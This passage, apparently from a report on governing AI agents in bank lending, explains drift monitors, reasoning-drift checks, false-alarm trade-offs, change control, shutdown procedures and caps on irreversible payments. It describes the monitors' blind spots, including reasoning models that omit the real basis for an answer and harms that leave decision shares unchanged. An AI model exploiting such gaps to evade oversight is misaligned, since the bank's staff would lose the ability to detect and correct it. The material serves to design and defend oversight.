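The same researchers propose a general-purpose monitor called *M*₂. The bank sorts the agents' decisions into categories and compares the share in each category with the share it expects:

*M*₂ = 1 − JS/ln 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much two sets of shares differ. To calculate it, the bank averages the two sets, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. The distance of shares *p* from average shares *m* is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*m*) over the categories. Dividing JS by ln 2 scales it to between 0 and 1. *M*₂ is therefore 1 when the observed shares match the expected ones, and 0 when the two sets have no category in common.

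Suppose the bank expects the workflow to approve 50% of applications and refuse 50%, but one day it approves 70% and refuses 30%. The average of the expected and actual rates is 60% approved and 40% refused.

observed: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216

expected: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

JS = (0.0216 + 0.0204)/2 = 0.0210, so *M*₂ = 1 − 0.0210/0.693 = 0.97

The workflow has approved 200 more applications than expected, but the measure has fallen by only 3%. A manager who reads 0.97 as "97% normal" will badly underestimate the change. Even an alarm set at 0.99 would not go off if the approval rate rose from 50% to 61%. With 1,000 applications a day, random variation alone would take *M*₂ below 0.999 on only about one day in 50, so the bank can set the alarm much closer to 1. It should base the level on its own records, because real approval rates also vary with the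 season and the day of the week.

Banks already use a similar measure, the population stability index, to check whether a scorecard's applicants have changed. The index for the shift above is 0.17, and a common rule of thumb is to investigate anything over 0.1. The Santander researchers want *M*₂ tested against this index and other simple measures, and say their architecture should be revised if *M*₂ adds nothing to them.

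Their own test simulated 200 episodes, half of them with a drift in behaviour. Each episode had 300 steps, with 400 sampled decisions per step in eight categories, one of which was prohibited. In the drifting episodes, decisions first shifted among the permitted categories for 70 steps. The share of prohibited decisions then began to rise towards 35%, and the researchers counted a violation once it passed 10%. *M*₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited decisions. Both monitors were limited to false alarms in at most 5% of normal episodes.

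The long warning depended on the simulation's first phase, which was designed to produce early signs. A provider's faulty update could cause prohibited actions immediately, with no earlier reshuffling to detect. Both monitors eventually separated normal from drifting episodes perfectly, so the simulation is evidence only that *M*₂ detects this kind of drift earlier.

*M*₂ also misses any harm that leaves the shares unchanged. If the workflow wrongly approves 20 weak firms and wrongly refuses 20 sound ones, the approval rate is still 50%. If the categories do not separate groups of applicants, one group's approvals can fall while another's rise without changing the shares. And if the bank sets the expected shares from the workflow's first month, any error present from the start, such as the "revenue" error, would be built into those shares and pass for normal behaviour.

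### Monitoring an agent's reasoning

An agent's reasons can also change while its decisions stay stable. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but now on grounds that an attacker could exploit. To detect such a change, they monitor the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts.

Software turns each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average vector from validation serves as the baseline. For an agent in the highest risk tier, the baseline needs at least 500 runs, and validators have to read at least a tenth of them to confirm that the reasoning is acceptable. In live use, the software averages the latest 100 runs and calculates

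drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

The drift is zero if the two averages point in the same direction. Random variation always produces some drift, so the bank needs a threshold that normal behaviour seldom exceeds.

A simple way to set a drift threshold is to split the 500 validation runs into halves many times, measure the drift between the halves, and choose the level that only 5% of the comparisons exceed. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this method flagged about 90% of normal top-tier agents, because the variance of an average depends on how many runs go into it. For two halves, the combined variance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In live use, the software compares the 500 validation runs with 100 live runs, which gives 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The simulated vectors had 128 numbers each, and with that many numbers random drift stays close to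 its average, so this 50% increase pushes almost every normal agent over the threshold.

Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the validation runs fixes this by making the calibration match the live comparison. With that threshold, the monitor passed all ten normal agents in the simulation and flagged all seven whose reasoning had drifted. But the simulation used artificial vectors and ran no language model, and the drifted agents were easy to detect, scoring 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. It is good evidence for the calibration method but provides little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a subtle change in a real agent.

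A bank cannot monitor a model's reasoning if the provider hides it. If the provider supplies summaries of the reasoning instead, a change in the software that writes them could look like a change in the agent.

Even an agent's complete written reasoning may omit what drove its action. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge this, citing research from 2023, and treat the text as a proxy. Anthropic researchers found further evidence in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and examined cases in which the model used the hint to reach its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

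Suppose the credit agent starts to rely on an improper reason in 20% of applications, and its reasoning mentions that reason in a quarter of those applications. Only 5% of all the reasoning texts would mention it, and the average vector might barely change. Drift in the reasoning is a good reason to read some cases, but a lack of drift is weak evidence that the agent is behaving as before.

### False alarms and delays

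Every added monitor brings more false alarms. If the bank runs 50 independent monitors and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%

Over 250 working days, the bank should expect about 125 false alarms. If a real fault occurs once every 100 working days and the monitors always catch it, only about one alarm in 50 will be real. Staff who so rarely find a real fault are likely to start closing alarms without investigating them.

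The bank can reduce each monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, so that false alarms occur on 4.9% of days, but a fault must then be larger to trigger an alarm. It can instead respond only when the same monitor raises an alarm two days in a row. If the days are independent, false alarms then occur on only about 0.5% of days, but the agents process another 1,000 applications while the bank waits.

Shorter delays also matter. If the 1,000 applications arrive evenly over 24 hours, 250 go through during a six-hour delay. At 400 loans of $100,000 each per day, the payment agent sends out $10 million in those six hours. If all the applications arrive during an eight-hour working day, a six-hour delay lets 750 through.

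Some of the delay is unavoidable because a monitor needs enough decisions to tell a fault from chance. Suppose the approval rate rises from 50% to 55%, and the bank sets its alarm so that random variation alone triggers it in 5% of checks. A monitor that checks a day's 1,000 decisions together has an 89% chance of catching the rise on the first day. One that checks 250 decisions every six hours has a 35% chance at each check. The shorter interval catches large, sudden faults sooner, so the bank may want both.

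Software can check an action before it happens if the rule applies to single actions, as a payment limit does. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) estimates that 50 agents can have more than 10,000 interactions an hour. The best conventional monitoring tools in its comparison took 15 seconds to detect a violation, long enough for about 42 more interactions. The paper's system responded in under 200 milliseconds and cut the share of violations that escaped by 97.6%. Faster responses do not help with detecting a gap in approval rates between groups, which nobody can measure until hundreds of applicants have received decisions.

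### Which changes require new tests

Many faults come from deliberate changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat any new wording of an agent's instructions as a model change that requires validation. The bank keeps a register of approved instructions, and software suspends the agent if the fingerprint of the running version does not match the approved one.

Under the proposed schedule, a bank would compare fingerprints at every run for top-tier agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest. A middle-tier document agent could therefore work for a day with altered instructions and pass 1,000 summaries to the credit agent before the next check. Comparing fingerprints takes almost no computing time, so a bank may as well do it at every run for every agent.

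The rules for changing agents cover new instructions and new foundation models. In a workflow, the bank also has to retest unchanged agents when their inputs or the agents they interact with change.

| Change | What the bank should retest |
|---|---|
| New version of foundation model X | All four agents that run on X, first separately and then in the full workflow |
| New instructions for the credit agent | The credit agent, and its handovers to the scorecard and the offer agent |
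| New tool or permission for the offer agent | The offer agent, and every path on which the new permission could combine with another agent's |
| New summary format from the document agent | The credit and fraud agents, which read the summaries |
| Refitted scorecard or new cut-off | The scorecard, and the credit agent's use of its result |
| New kind of attack | Every agent that reads text from outsiders |

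The amount of testing can depend on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions might require testing on 100 past applications instead of 3,000. But small changes can add up. If the bank accepts any rewording that moves the approval rate by less than one percentage point, ten rewordings could move it by almost ten points without failing a test. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through full validation, as well as with the version it replaces.

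The monitors need change control too. Narayanan and Nagaraj's drift measure depends on the software that turns reasoning into vectors, and an update to that software makes every baseline useless. They recommend locking the software's version and recalculating all the baselines whenever the bank updates it.

### When a vendor updates or withdraws a model

Nagaraj and Lee would have a bank revalidate after every new version of a foundation model. Narayanan and Nagaraj would go further and suspend every affected agent immediately, discard its baseline and reinstate it only after it passes validation again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers.

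In the lending workflow, that rule would stop four of the five agents whenever the provider updated X. Reviewing 3,000 trials for each of the four, at 15 minutes per trial, would take 3,000 hours, or nearly eight weeks for ten people. The rule is practical only if the bank chooses when the update happens. The contract should let the bank stay on a named version of X for a fixed period after a new one comes out. With 60 days' notice, about nine full-time reviewers could finish the agents' separate tests while the old version kept working, but the workflow tests would need more time.

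A provider can also change what a model does without changing its name, for example by adjusting a safety filter. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software checks the provider's current version every hour for top-tier agents, but this detects only changes the provider announces. To look for unannounced changes, the bank can run the same saved applications through the agents every morning and compare the results with those of earlier days. It should replace some of the applications regularly, in case engineers start tuning the agents to pass the test.

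If the provider withdraws X, the bank needs a replacement it has already tested. This could be a spare version of the credit agent built on foundation model Y, but its validation goes out of date as the other agents change. The bank would have to keep retesting the spare in the current workflow, perhaps on 100 applications a month.

If the bank stops an agent and has no spare, people have to do the work. Five underwriters at 15 minutes per application can handle 160 a day, so if 1,000 arrive each day, the backlog would grow by 840 a day. The bank would soon have to stop accepting applications or warn applicants of long delays, and it should decide in advance which it would do. It can go back to an earlier version only for the parts it controls, such as its own instructions, or while the provider still runs the old model.

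### From closer review to shutdown

When a monitor raises an alarm, the bank rarely knows at first whether anything is wrong. Stopping all lending over each false alarm would be too expensive, but waiting for certainty could be worse. The Santander researchers recommend that the bank first monitor the agents more closely, then, if necessary, reduce their authority, isolate them and shut them down in a controlled way.

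| Response | When to use it | What changes | Unfinished applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | One monitor passes its threshold | Staff read a sample of recent cases | Continue as normal |
| Reduced authority | The alarm persists, or a second monitor agrees | An employee approves every payment | Wait for approval |
| Isolation | Staff find flawed loans | The agents run on copies of the data, and employees make the decisions | Pass to employees |
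| Shutdown | Money is going to the wrong accounts, or an attack is under way | The bank revokes the agents' logins and cancels their scheduled tasks | Stay frozen until staff have checked each one |

The bank does not have to go through the steps in order. If the payment agent starts paying strangers, the right first response is to shut it down. The Santander researchers would let an agent's authority be reduced immediately, but would require formal human approval to restore or extend it and, where the stakes are high, independent evidence as well.

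Narayanan and Nagaraj have a simpler version for drift in an agent's reasoning. When drift is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, the agent keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. Above 1.5 times, the software stops the agent and everything downstream of it, under the blocking rule in the inventory. It also stops them if the review is still open after a set time, two days for top-tier agents. The deadline prevents people from ignoring an alarm, but it also gives a busy validator a reason to close the review early to keep lending going. Somebody should recheck a few closed reviews.

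Stopping the agents leaves some applications unfinished. If 1,000 applications arrive evenly over 24 hours and each spends two hours in the workflow, about 83 are in progress at any moment. Those that no agent has acted on can go back to the queue. If an applicant has accepted an offer, an employee has to take over the case quickly because the applicant may already have a contract with the bank.

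Payments that the agent has sent but not yet confirmed are the most dangerous. If staff assume that one of these payments failed and send it again, the borrower may receive the money twice. The bank can prevent this by giving each loan a unique payment reference and having the payment system reject any reference it has already used. Staff should rely on the payment system's records instead of the agent's report of what it did.

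The remaining agents also need a rule for when another agent stops responding. If the bank stops the fraud agent, the payment agent will receive neither a hold nor a clearance. If the payment agent is designed to pay unless it finds a hold, it would then send out every loan without a fraud check. It should instead pay only after it receives a clearance.

Before it restarts the workflow, the bank has to find everything the faulty agent affected. Restoring the credit agent's old instructions does not remove the notes the faulty version left in the case file, and other agents may still read them. Staff can use the version records to list every application handled since the last known good check, then correct the notes and review the loans. A bank should also practise the whole procedure, because a shutdown that works in the test environment may fail if a live agent has a second login that nobody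 listed.

The Santander researchers have not shown that graduated responses work in a bank. They propose testing them with inserted faults and measuring how long violations last, how far they exceed the limit, how often the bank restricts a sound agent, and how much delay customers suffer.

### Irreversible acts

All of these responses begin after something has gone wrong. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, a bank cannot replace prevention with detection and repair, however much it spends on them. They prove this for a simplified agent.

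One paper divides the agent's financial losses into recoverable losses and an irreversible catastrophe. Review and repair can reduce the recoverable losses as close to zero as the bank likes. By assumption, they do not affect the catastrophe, and only a preventive control, such as removing a permission, makes it less likely. The bank sets a limit on the 99% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes.

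Since the total loss is never smaller than the catastrophic part, the expected shortfall can never fall below the catastrophe's own contribution. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and costs at least θ, then

99% expected shortfall ≥ θ × *p*/0.01

for any *p* up to 1%. Suppose an agent in the bank's treasury department has a 0.0001 probability per session of sending $1 million that the bank can never recover. In a million sessions, this happens about 100 times. The worst 1% of outcomes consists of 10,000 sessions, and spreading the $100 million loss over them gives an average of $10,000. Nagaraj and Lee use a limit of $2,500 in their illustration, so this agent would fail even if review and repair eliminated every other loss.

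In their own example, the catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and has a probability *p* of about 0.0059, so the minimum is about $29,700. The simulated figure was $148,000, because many of the simulated catastrophes cost far more than $50,000. A bank can calculate the minimum before it builds any controls, but it needs an estimate of *p*, which is hard to get for rare events. After 3,000 trials with no catastrophe, *p* could still be as high as 0.001, and the minimum for the treasury agent would then be $100,000.

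Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion depends on the assumption that review cannot stop the catastrophic act, and note that a bank has to justify this assumption for each system. If an employee checks every treasury payment before it is sent and stops 80% of the catastrophic ones, *p* falls to 0.00002 and the minimum to $2,000. This is below the $2,500 limit, but other losses in the worst 1% of sessions could then add no more than $500 to the average without exceeding it. Review would have to stop at least 75% of catastrophic payments to bring the minimum down to the limit.

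A check needs to come before the agent's act is complete. An alert after an irrevocable payment cannot bring the money back, but a one-hour hold on large payments gives a reviewer time to cancel them. Theft of a customer file is harder to stop in time, because an agent can copy the file in seconds.

A bank that relies on review has to show that its reviewers catch enough bad payments. If they catch 80 of 100 planted in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. At 71%, the minimum expected shortfall is $2,900, which is over the limit. A rushed reviewer, or one who has come to trust the agent, may do worse on real payments than on the test.

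The number of sessions is another reason to prefer prevention, and this reason does not depend on the assumption. In an earlier simulation in the same paper, reviewers stopped 90% of the catastrophic actions they examined. Because their capacity was limited, the chance of a catastrophe never fell below about 0.00066 per session, or 660 in a million sessions. If the treasury agent runs 50,000 sessions a year and reviewers stop 80% of the catastrophic payments, the bank meets the $2,500 limit on this risk but should still expect to lose $1 million a year.

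Removing the agent's permission to make large payments would avoid that loss. If the agent needs to make some payments, capping its total payments at $250,000 per session would reduce the minimum expected shortfall to $2,500 without any review. A $250,000 cap on each payment would not be enough, because the agent could still lose $1 million in four payments.
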